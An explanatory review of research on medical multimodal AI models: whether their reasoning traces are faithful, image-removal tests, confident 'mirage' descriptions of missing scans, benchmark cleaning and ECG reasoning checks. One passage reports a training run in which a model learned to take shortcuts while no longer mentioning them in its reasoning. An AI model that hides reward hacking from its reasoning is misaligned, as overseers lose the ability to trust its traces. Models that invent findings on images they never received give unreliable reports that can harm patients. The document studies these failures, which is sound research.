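A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its reasoning is correct. The review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a diagnostic model that was right 95% of the time although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a clinical psychologist rated 48 traces from a small model used to detect depression and found recurring, unverified clinical details. The best group of traces averaged 2.83 for this kind of problem on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best.

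A trace agrees with the answer if a reader would reach the same answer from the trace alone. A tester can hide the model's answer, ask someone to choose one based on the trace, and compare the two. Shuffling the options is a useful extra check because a model that has learned to favour option B may pick it whatever the trace contains. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) uses both kinds of test on general images.

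A trace is faithful if it states what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers can't establish this just by reading the trace. They have to change something, such as a statement in the trace, and see whether the answer changes to match.

| Trace | True? | Agrees with the answer? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | No, it describes a tumour that isn't there | No | Unlikely, because the answer contradicts it |
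| Brain CT | Partly, but wrong about how blood looks | Yes | Unknown |
| Chest X-ray | Partly, but the effusion is probably wrong | No | Unlikely, though the model may have copied the words "No Finding" from the trace |

A trace can be valuable even when it contains a medical error, if it faithfully shows how the model reached its answer. Another of the nine traces reaches the correct answer of pneumonia after treating darker lungs as a sign of increased opacity, which looks whiter on an X-ray. If the model does read X-rays this way, the trace reveals a dangerous fault, but if it reached the answer some other way, correcting the trace would not change how it reads them.

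### Experiments that change the trace

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran the most direct test so far of whether medical models that read images use their own reasoning. They took two open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and gave each 1,000 questions about radiology images. After each model had written its reasoning, another language model changed one clinical detail. For example, if LLaVA-Med had described an enlarged heart and answered "yes" to a question about enlargement, the edited version might describe a normal heart, which implies "no". The main results cover questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. The score is:

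faithfulness score = answers that changed to the implied value / edits that should have changed the answer

Bhowal and colleagues tested each edit in two ways. They added the edited text to the question as outside evidence, and separately put it in place of the model's own reasoning for the model to continue. When they reworded the reasoning without changing any facts, at most 3.3% of answers changed, so the models were responding to the clinical detail rather than the new wording.

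| Edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| All edits, as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own reasoning: whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own reasoning: size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Own reasoning: left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

The figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 edits, but they are worrying. If a model's reasoning places a collapsed lung on the left and its answer places it on the right, a doctor could put a chest drain in the wrong side.

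A high score shows that a model's answer depends on the text just before it, but not what led the model to write that text. Bhowal and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that an auditor who reads a high-scoring model's reasoning is reading what produced the answer, and that such reasoning can support accountability. A model could favour "pneumonia" because of a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, write a description that fits pneumonia, and then base its answer on the description. It would pass the test even though its trace never mentioned the label.

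Detecting that requires changing the input. Bhowal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moll and colleagues gave chest X-ray models a false opinion attributed to a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box on the image, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Hints in text changed the explanations more than hints in the image did, and a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its explanations. Another test is to remove the image, and some models describe images they never received.

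Longer traces may depend less on any single step. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises a study by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted reasoning steps one at a time from answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer, and deletions improved answers about as often as they made them worse. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the higher scores above. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and MedGemma's 30, so one edit could change the whole argument, whereas a long trace may repeat the same point. QoQ-Med's published traces run to hundreds of words, so its results could look more like those of Afolabi and colleagues. Nobody appears to have run either test on QoQ-Med, or on traces about ECG signals.

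There is also indirect evidence that traces affect answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, asked seven models to answer questions about medical images either directly or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning lowered average accuracy for all seven, from 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 points for Hulu-Med, a medical model. If the reasoning had no effect on the answers, accuracy should have changed little. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's first description of the image is often wrong and that later steps build on the mistake. In support of this, three of four models did slightly better with reasoning than without it when given expert-level descriptions and the location of the important region.

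### How training shapes a trace

QoQ-Med's reward does not check the content of its traces. Rewarding only answers can make a model's reasoning disagree with its answers more often. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracked this as a model was trained on general images. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but the share of cases where the reasoning and the answer disagreed also rose, from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. QoQ-Med's training could have had a similar effect, which would help explain the MRI and X-ray traces, but Dai and colleagues report no figures on disagreement.

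One remedy is to train on better traces. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues built OpenMedReason, a dataset of about 450,000 examples, of which 196,000 draw on images and text from published biomedical papers. For these, a medical model drafts a trace using the correct answer and the source text. GPT-5-mini removes unsupported claims and rewrites the trace to give the type of image, the visible evidence, its interpretation and the answer, in that order. GPT-5 then discards traces that don't justify the answer or that go beyond the source. Training on the dataset raised average accuracy by 21.2%, and judges preferred the new traces to the original model's in 93.7% of comparisons.

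The published sources probably make these traces more accurate. But each trace was written to justify a known answer, not to record how someone reached it. A doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis considers other possibilities and sometimes changes their mind. A model that learns from tidy justifications may learn to write one for any answer, including a wrong one, and measures of accuracy or preference would not reveal this.

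Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, had three doctors write the reasoning instead, for about 12,000 brain MRI slices from people with and without dementia. For each slice, the doctors drew boxes around important regions, described what they saw, graded brain shrinkage on standard scales and gave a diagnosis. The annotation took about 2,100 hours of expert work. Models trained on it were 4 to 5 points more accurate than models trained on traces that GPT-4.1 wrote from the correct answers. GPT-4.1 also invented some findings. For one slice, it described a mass pressing on the left frontal lobe, where the doctors had noted only the widening of a small fissure.

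Expert traces improved grounding but did not solve it. For one model, ExGra-Med, the overlap between its boxes and the doctors' boxes rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. When Le-Duc and colleagues gave ExGra-Med the correct boxes, its accuracy was 62% with the boxes written as coordinates in the text and 73% with them drawn on the image, so the model was making little use of the coordinates. QoQ-Med writes its boxes after its trace, so they can't have guided the reasoning. A well-placed box therefore does not show that the trace, however convincing, is about that part of the image.

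When Le-Duc and colleagues also supplied the doctors' descriptions, accuracy rose to 99%. They take this as evidence that a correct description makes the diagnosis almost trivial. It could also mean that the descriptions nearly gave the diagnosis away. The 1,542 slices in the test set also came from only nine patients.

Another remedy is to reward or penalise the written steps. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) used heavier penalties for mistakes early in the reasoning when the final answer was wrong, which cut early failures from 58.6% to 13.4%. *MedAD-R1* (2026) rewards traces for matching the image and for supporting the answer.

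Google found that this approach can backfire. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, had affected the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same in a similar run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

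The medical equivalent would be penalising traces such as "the ECG is unclear, but the patient is 61 and smokes, so a heart attack is likely". The model might learn to read ECGs better, or it might keep guessing from the patient's age but cite a raised ST segment as the reason. Rewarding true descriptions seems safer than penalising traces that reveal a guess, because the model can get the reward by reading the image correctly. But this works only if the judge can tell whether a description is true. If the judge is a language model that reads scans poorly, training will favour whatever descriptions it scores highly, true or not. Developers who reward the reasoning therefore need to test faithfulness again afterwards.

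### What a trace offers a doctor

For a doctor making a decision, the best argument for traces is that they contain claims to check. In the chest X-ray example, the answer "No Findings" gives the doctor nothing to look for, but the trace mentions a pacemaker, which the doctor can confirm in seconds and which shows that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning4Sciences* adds that experts use traces to check whether a model has skipped an essential step, such as looking for a reason not to give a drug. These uses don't require the trace to be faithful, because a true observation is useful even if it played no part in the model's answer.

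The argument against relying on explanations is that they can make a wrong answer more convincing, or at least fail to make it less convincing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and 4.4 with one. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without an explanation and 9.1 with one.

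The explanations in that study were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, they often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning. But showing them gave a benefit of only 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Written traces might do better, because a sentence is easier to check than a highlighted area, or worse, because clinicians may trust fluent medical prose as they would a colleague. A randomised comparison of the same answers with true traces, false traces and no traces would help settle this.

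QoQ-Med's reasoning traces are also long, and much of the text is general background, such as an explanation of what an MRI scanner is. A doctor in an emergency department is unlikely to read several hundred words to find one false statement about blood, especially when the answer looks right. A short list of findings, each linked to a place on the image, would probably be safer than the full trace.

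### What an investigator and a regulator need

After a patient is harmed, an investigator wants to know why the model gave its answer and whether it would do so again. The trace is a good source of leads. In Google's run, for example, the model initially mentioned almost 89% of its shortcuts. But a trace that omits the real cause can misdirect the investigation, and some causes would never appear in a trace, such as the change of image file format that was the main problem in the silent trial of kidney ultrasound described earlier.

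An investigation would need at least these records as well:

- the images and signals exactly as the model received them, after any resizing or conversion, and a note of any that were missing
- the full text given to the model, including instructions, the patient's record and any list of allowed answers
- the exact versions of the model, its encoders and the surrounding software
- the settings that control randomness in the output
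- the complete output, including boxes and anything the software removed before display
- what appeared on the doctor's screen, and when
- the doctor's own assessment before seeing the output, and what the doctor did afterwards

The first item matters because QoQ-Med receives only four frames of a CT scan. If it missed a clot, the investigator would need to know whether any of those frames showed the clot. The full text matters because one wrong sentence can outweigh the image. When Bhowal and colleagues gave MedGemma edited reasoning as outside evidence, it abandoned 172 of its 374 correct answers. LLaVA-Med adopted the edited finding in 34.3% of cases when it was labelled "Evidence", but in only 16.0% when it was labelled "Your own earlier finding".

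With these records and the model's weights, an investigator can rerun the case with a suspicious note removed or the image format corrected, and see whether the answer changes. This gives much better evidence of the cause than the trace does. Open models such as QoQ-Med have an advantage here because a hospital can keep the exact version it used, whereas with a closed model the investigator depends on the company to preserve that version and provide access.

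A regulator has to judge how a model will behave across thousands of patients, so a few persuasive traces are weak evidence. Better evidence would be the share of statements that are true, the share of traces that agree with their answers, and the results of faithfulness tests, all measured on the kind of patients the model is meant for. Bhowal and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness separately for each type of finding, since an average would hide the poor results for left and right. Once a model is in use, the rate of disagreement between traces and answers could also serve as a warning. Software can check every case for disagreement without knowing the correct diagnosis, and a sudden rise would suggest that something about the patients, the inputs or the model had changed.

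## Tests that take the image away

The simplest way to check whether a model's answer depends on the image is to ask the same question without the image. If the model still answers correctly, it must have relied on the text or on memory, or guessed. The tester only needs to see the answers, so this works on closed commercial models too. Editing the model's reasoning trace can show whether the answer depends on the trace, but not whether either depends on the image.

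### Exam questions without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran a series of such tests at Microsoft Research. They used 743 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short text with one or more images, such as a scan, a skin photograph or a tissue slide.

Without the images, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the NEJM questions and from 86.59% to 82.91% on the JAMA questions. On JAMA, its number of correct answers fell by only 42, from 988 to 946. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.9 percentage points on NEJM and 9.9 on JAMA.

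Text can legitimately carry diagnostic information, so a high score without the image isn't necessarily a fault. A doctor who reads a patient's history and blood results can often name the disease before opening the scan. The clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that text alone was enough for most JAMA questions, so GPT-5's 83% mainly reflects how much the questions' text reveals.

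Relying on text becomes a problem when the text is wrong. Buckley (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested four models on 1,014 medical cases and found that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of informative text. But even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy, and did so sharply in cases the models had got right from the image alone. Doctors who order an X-ray often write down what they suspect, and a model that mostly repeats their suspicion is of little use as a second opinion.

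Models also seem much weaker when given only the image. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten models averaged 88.4% on text tasks about low back pain but did poorly on images alone, though the image test was exploratory.

### Questions that need the image

Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text often asks only for the diagnosis and lists five options, so guessing should give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the image and still scored 37.71% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored between 33% and 38% without the image.

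GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer. The scoring treats a refusal as a mistake, so the safest behaviour received the lowest score. In one published example, however, GPT-4o diagnosed bleeding around the brain even though it had no image.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, a Stanford study, propose a simple measure of how much accuracy survives without the image:

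mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

A score of 1 means that the image made no difference. One weakness is that the measure gives credit for lucky guesses. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies corrects for this:

corrected score = (accuracy without − chance) / (accuracy with − chance)

For GPT-5, the results are:

| Questions | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
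|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA (four options) | 86.59% | 82.91% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| NEJM (five options) | 80.89% | 67.56% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.28% | 37.71% | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The correction makes little difference on JAMA but a large one on the 175 questions, where GPT-5 keeps 38% of its advantage over guessing rather than 57%. Even 38% is far too high, because nobody should be able to answer these questions without the images.

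Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks. The models' average mirage scores were 70–80%, and scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Some of the gap between medical and general benchmarks may come from chance, which matters even more for yes-or-no questions. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even if the text contained no clues.

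QoQ-Med's 32B model reached 88.9% accuracy on the mammograms in CMMD, but its scores suggest that it gave every patient the same diagnosis. If so, it would have done just as well without the images, and its mirage score would be 1.

### Changing the options

Models could beat chance without the image if the answer options contained clues. Gu and colleagues first tested this by shuffling the options, which lowered GPT-5's score without the image from 37.71% to 32.00%. They took the drop as evidence that models rely on the position of the answers. This evidence is weak, because the drop amounts to only ten questions, and shuffling with the image present raised GPT-5's score by eight questions. Shuffling didn't change o4-mini's score without the image.

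Gu and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they kept the correct answer and replaced one to four of the wrong options with irrelevant options from other questions.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 fell to chance, so its advantage must have come from the original set of options. It may have memorised the set, since many of the questions are online. It may also have inferred the answer from similarities among the options, because exam writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. Unpublished questions would help separate these explanations, since a model can't have memorised them.

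When given the image, GPT-5 did better as the wrong options became easier to rule out, as a doctor would. Oddly, Gu and colleagues count this improvement as a weakness in each model's "robustness score". The improvement accounts for more than 40% of GPT-5's penalty on this test. Their claim that newer models may be more brittle than older ones deserves some caution because it is based partly on this score.

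Newer models also did better on the stricter tests. On the 175 questions with images, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o. Gu and colleagues accept that the gains reflect real ability but call them modest.

### Swapping the image

For another test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions whose answers depend on specific visual features. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. They conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers and don't properly interpret the images.

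The result is also evidence that GPT-5 uses images. A model that ignored them would keep giving its old answer and score close to zero, but GPT-5 found the new answer more than half the time. In one question, the original image showed dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. GPT-5 switched to the correct answer when the new image showed an infected heart valve or lichen planus, a type of rash. When the new image showed porphyria, which can also affect the skin, GPT-5 gave its old answer, dermatomyositis.

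Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. The new images came from Google Image Search, whereas journals pick quiz images because they show a disease well. It would help to know how many of the wrong answers were correct for the original image. A model that repeats that answer is ignoring or overriding the new image, while one that picks a third disease may have misread it.

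### Descriptions of missing images

Multiple-choice questions push a model to pick an answer, so guessing is understandable. Asadi and colleagues therefore also asked open questions. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage, meaning a confident description of something the model never received, if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

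All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. A developer might well add that instruction to make a medical model more careful.

The descriptions were detailed and looked like real reports. When asked about a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured radiology report with the conclusion "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". Gemini 3 Pro, asked about a missing brain scan, described a large stroke, including the artery involved. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

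Asadi and colleagues next examined which diseases a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing image: an ECG, a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them, and many were serious. When the ECG was missing, the model often reported a heart attack with a raised ST segment, a diagnosis that normally leads to an emergency procedure to open the blocked artery.

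This experiment tested only one model, and the prompt was leading because it called for a "final diagnosis" and wrongly listed one attachment. But a hospital's software could easily send a similar prompt after a failed upload.

Mirages of normal findings, like the normal X-ray GPT-5 described, may be more dangerous than invented diseases because they give nobody a reason to check. A doctor would probably look at the actual ECG if a model invented a heart attack.

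### A chest X-ray model that never saw an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well a model could do from text clues alone. They took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with about 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

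The comparison with radiologists favors the text-only model, which was trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style and could learn which phrases tend to go with which answers. The radiologists had to read the X-rays. The result shows that ReXVQA's questions contain clues to their answers, but not that other models use those clues to the same extent.

However, it undermines any claim that beating radiologists on this benchmark shows a model can read X-rays. Any developer who trains and tests on questions from the same source faces a similar risk. Training a small text-only model on the questions can check for this and takes little compute.

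### Guessing and mirage modes

Benchmark designers have long known that the text of a question can contain clues to its answer. A common way to remove such questions is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and drop the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this misses many of the clues. Without the images, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when they told it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, accuracy was higher without the warning in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

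Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have two modes. In guessing mode, a model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the text. In mirage mode, it behaves as if it had seen the image and draws on subtler patterns learned in training. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings. The warning also asked the model to explain its choice, which could have affected its accuracy. Either way, a test for text clues should use exactly the same prompt as the real benchmark and leave out only the image.

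### The B-Clean method

Asadi and colleagues turned that lesson into a method for cleaning existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean. It has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, with no warning that they are missing, and list the questions each model gets right.
2. Remove every question that appears on any of the lists.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, then remove any other questions it can answer.
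4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it, without the optional step, to three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level medical questions. The last three columns give accuracy with images, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
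| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean also removes questions that models guess correctly by luck, so its removal of three-quarters of these questions doesn't show that all of them were flawed. Suppose a benchmark has five options per question and no text clues. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a given question right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of the questions, even though none were flawed.

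The cleaned scores also understate how much the models use the images. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because B-Clean keeps only questions where a model's answer from the text alone was wrong. A model that gives that answer some weight will do badly even if it gets useful information from the image. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

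The method is useful for comparing models. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the original MMMU-Pro but had no lead after cleaning, so the lead may have come largely from text. Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three cleaned benchmarks, including by 13 points on MedXpertQA-MM. This is further evidence that newer models are better at using images.

The counts behind the table also contradict one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images, and images added 36.7 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim looks too strong for this model.

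### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss, which rewards a correct answer however the model arrives at it. They calculate how much a model can gain by using the image:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given the image V as well. The better the question text predicts the answer, the less a model gains from using the image. Suppose the answer to a certain type of yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time. A model that ignores the image can get its average loss down to 0.33. If the image always settles the answer, the lowest possible loss is zero, so learning to read the image can lower the loss by another 0.33. If "yes"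 and "no" were equally common, it could lower the loss by 0.69.

Training also rarely includes questions with a missing or unrelated image, so models don't learn during training to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model instead answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. This could explain the serious diagnoses, since datasets tend to include images because they show something noteworthy.

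In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that mirages are two different failures. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from clues in the text without forming an internal image. In the other, the model forms a false internal image and answers as if it were real. GPT-5's success on the 175 NEJM questions looks like the first kind, and the kidney on a missing slide looks like the second.

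Ben-Levi and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as genuine if the model instead responded that it needed the missing image. They then trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to tell the two groups apart. They did this for two open models and largely dropped a third because it almost never responded that an image was missing.

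Simple probes were right 72–75% of the time on VQA-RAD, where the text offers few clues, and 57% and 68% of the time on MedXpertQA, where it offers more. Ben-Levi and colleagues think the signal is clearer on VQA-RAD because more of its mirages involve false images. Probes that compared two matched responses reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD, but a hospital would have only one response to check.

The labels can be wrong. A model might predict pneumonia from the text alone and then, when given the X-ray, use it to correctly confirm the diagnosis. Because the two responses match, the second would be labeled mirage-like even though the model had used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and leave the causal tests to later work. If they are right, removing text clues from benchmarks and training data would address only the first kind.

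### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the training. They first taught the part of the model that handles images to match each question with the right image. They then showed the model each training question four times: with the right image, with a black image, with a wrong image of the same kind and with a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response in the last three cases was to decline to answer.

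The study tested ten open models on 1,000 new questions, some in several versions. The models produced mirages for 45–88% of the blank or wrong images before the extra training and 3–18% afterwards. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

The method also made models sometimes refuse to answer when they had the right image. Across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A developer would therefore have to measure the rate for each trained version.

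Most of these open models are fairly old, and the leading models in the Microsoft and Stanford studies date from 2025. Published retests on models released since mid-2026 appear scarce, so current mirage rates could be quite different. Ahmed and colleagues also gave their questions, without the images, to five models through the developers' APIs. On 46% of the questions, at least one of the five was right, so text clues are still a problem for benchmark writers.

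### A failed upload in a hospital

In a typical hospital, the X-ray machine sends each image to a central archive. Software built around a multimodal clinical model would fetch the image, add the patient's record and a question, and send everything to the model. The fetch could fail because the archive responds too slowly or the software can't open the file. If the software then sends the text without the image, the text may still refer to an attached chest X-ray.

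For the patient with chest pain, the model might then report clear lungs and a normal heart. The report would look like any other, and the software might copy it into the patient's record, where a second AI model could include it in a summary. A doctor considering a torn aorta might stop looking for one because of the report.

Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in the companies' ordinary chat products than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the chat products' rate to a similar level. So a doctor who sees a chat product flag a missing image can't assume that the hospital's version will do the same.

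The most reliable protection against a missing image is ordinary software that counts the files, checks that they open and are not blank, and stops the request if any check fails. Suppose the image is missing in 10 of 1,000 requests. The file check would catch all 10 and let the other 990 through. A model with the false refusal rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured would also refuse 35 to 250 of the valid requests. Training a model to decline when the image is missing is still worthwhile as a second layer, because file checks can also fail.

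Another safeguard is to run each case twice, with and without the image, and compare the responses. The Stanford group's cardiac model MARCUS builds on this approach, which researchers can also apply to ECG signals. If the two responses describe the same findings, the model may not have used the image. But the diagnosis alone is a poor basis for comparison, because a patient with a typical history and a matching X-ray should get the same diagnosis both times.

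A wrong image is harder to catch than a missing one. If the archive returns another patient's chest X-ray, the file opens normally and shows a chest, and the model may describe it accurately. Even a radiologist might not notice the error from the picture alone. Before sending anything to the model, the software has to check that the patient's identity and the date in the image file match the request.

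## Tests of whether models read the ECG

To test whether a model reads an ECG, researchers can remove or swap the ECG, just as they can an image. ECGs also allow a stricter test, because much of what doctors look for on them is measurable. If a model writes that the QRS complex lasts 150 milliseconds, software can measure the complex and check that figure. In one such test, the model ECG-R1 gave the right diagnosis about as often as two physicians did, but could rarely point to the heartbeats that supported it.

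### Three models built for ECGs

PULSE, GEM and ECG-R1 are open models that specialise in ECGs. In *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) designed PULSE to take ECGs as images because poorer clinics may have only a printout or a scan. They trained it on more than a million examples and report that it beat general models by 15% to 30% on average. A separate evaluation, *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, found PULSE only slightly better overall than ChatGPT-5, with inconsistent results across diagnoses.

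The GEM model has separate encoders for the raw ECG signal and an image of the ECG. In *GEM*, Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the image shows the overall pattern while the signal preserves fine timing. To produce the training text, software measured 14 features, such as QRS duration, in each of the twelve leads, and GPT-4o turned the measurements into about 30,000 explanations.

ECG-R1 (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes both forms. It writes a six-step reasoning trace before its diagnosis. Its developers designed it to reduce hallucinations, which are confident statements that the ECG does not support.

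### Perception and deduction

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) presents ECG_ReasonEval, a method that scores two parts of a reasoning trace separately. Perception is whether the features the trace describes are in the signal, and deduction is whether those features imply the diagnosis. In the paper's example, a trace states that the RR intervals (the times between one QRS spike and the next) are "irregularly irregular", a pattern that implies atrial fibrillation, a disorganised rhythm of the heart's upper chambers.

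To check perception, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 breaks the trace into findings and writes a short program to test each one. A separate network marks where each wave starts and ends, so the program can measure the RR intervals. Suppose the finding is an irregular rhythm with no pattern, and the intervals are 620, 910, 540, 780 and 1,050 milliseconds. Their mean is 780 and their standard deviation is 186, or 24% of the mean, whereas a steady rhythm might vary by a few per cent. The program should also look for a repeating pattern, because alternating short and long intervals are irregular but predictable. The finding is true if the intervals vary widely and follow no pattern.

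To check deduction, the method deletes the name of the diagnosis from the reasoning trace and searches for similar text in a database of diagnostic criteria compiled from Wikipedia and three medical reference sites. If four of the five closest entries describe atrial fibrillation, and the patient has it, the score is 0.8. A trace that mentions only an irregularly irregular rhythm might score lower, because other rhythms can be irregularly irregular too, and doctors also check that the P waves are missing.

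The deduction score is flawed because it counts entries that match the patient's true diagnosis, regardless of which diagnosis the model's reasoning supports. If a patient has a normal rhythm and the model wrongly describes irregular intervals, "atrial fibrillation" may be a sound deduction from a false observation, but it scores zero. Xu and colleagues report that diagnostic accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (r = 0.70) but only weakly with perception (r = 0.18). The first correlation is partly built in, because the deduction score itself depends on the true diagnosis. The second is more informative because it suggests that models can name the right diagnosis while misdescribing the signal.

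The perception check is imperfect but useful. It confirmed 83% of the findings in cardiologists' reports, and 67% of the reports passed in full, meaning that every finding was confirmed. A model as good as a cardiologist would therefore pass in full on about 67% of its reports. When the researchers reversed key words in the cardiologists' reports, such as changing "elevation" to "depression", only 12% passed in full.

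Xu and colleagues did not test PULSE, GEM or ECG-R1. They compared two models that take the raw signal, QoQ-Med and OpenTSLM, with two general models that received a picture. These are averages over the study's four tasks:

| Model | Findings confirmed | Traces with every finding confirmed | Deduction score (top five entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM (signal) | 58% | 13% | 0.13 |
| QoQ-Med (signal) | 55% | 8% | 0.14 |
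| Claude Opus 4.5 (picture) | 56% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (picture) | 65% | 16% | 0.35 |

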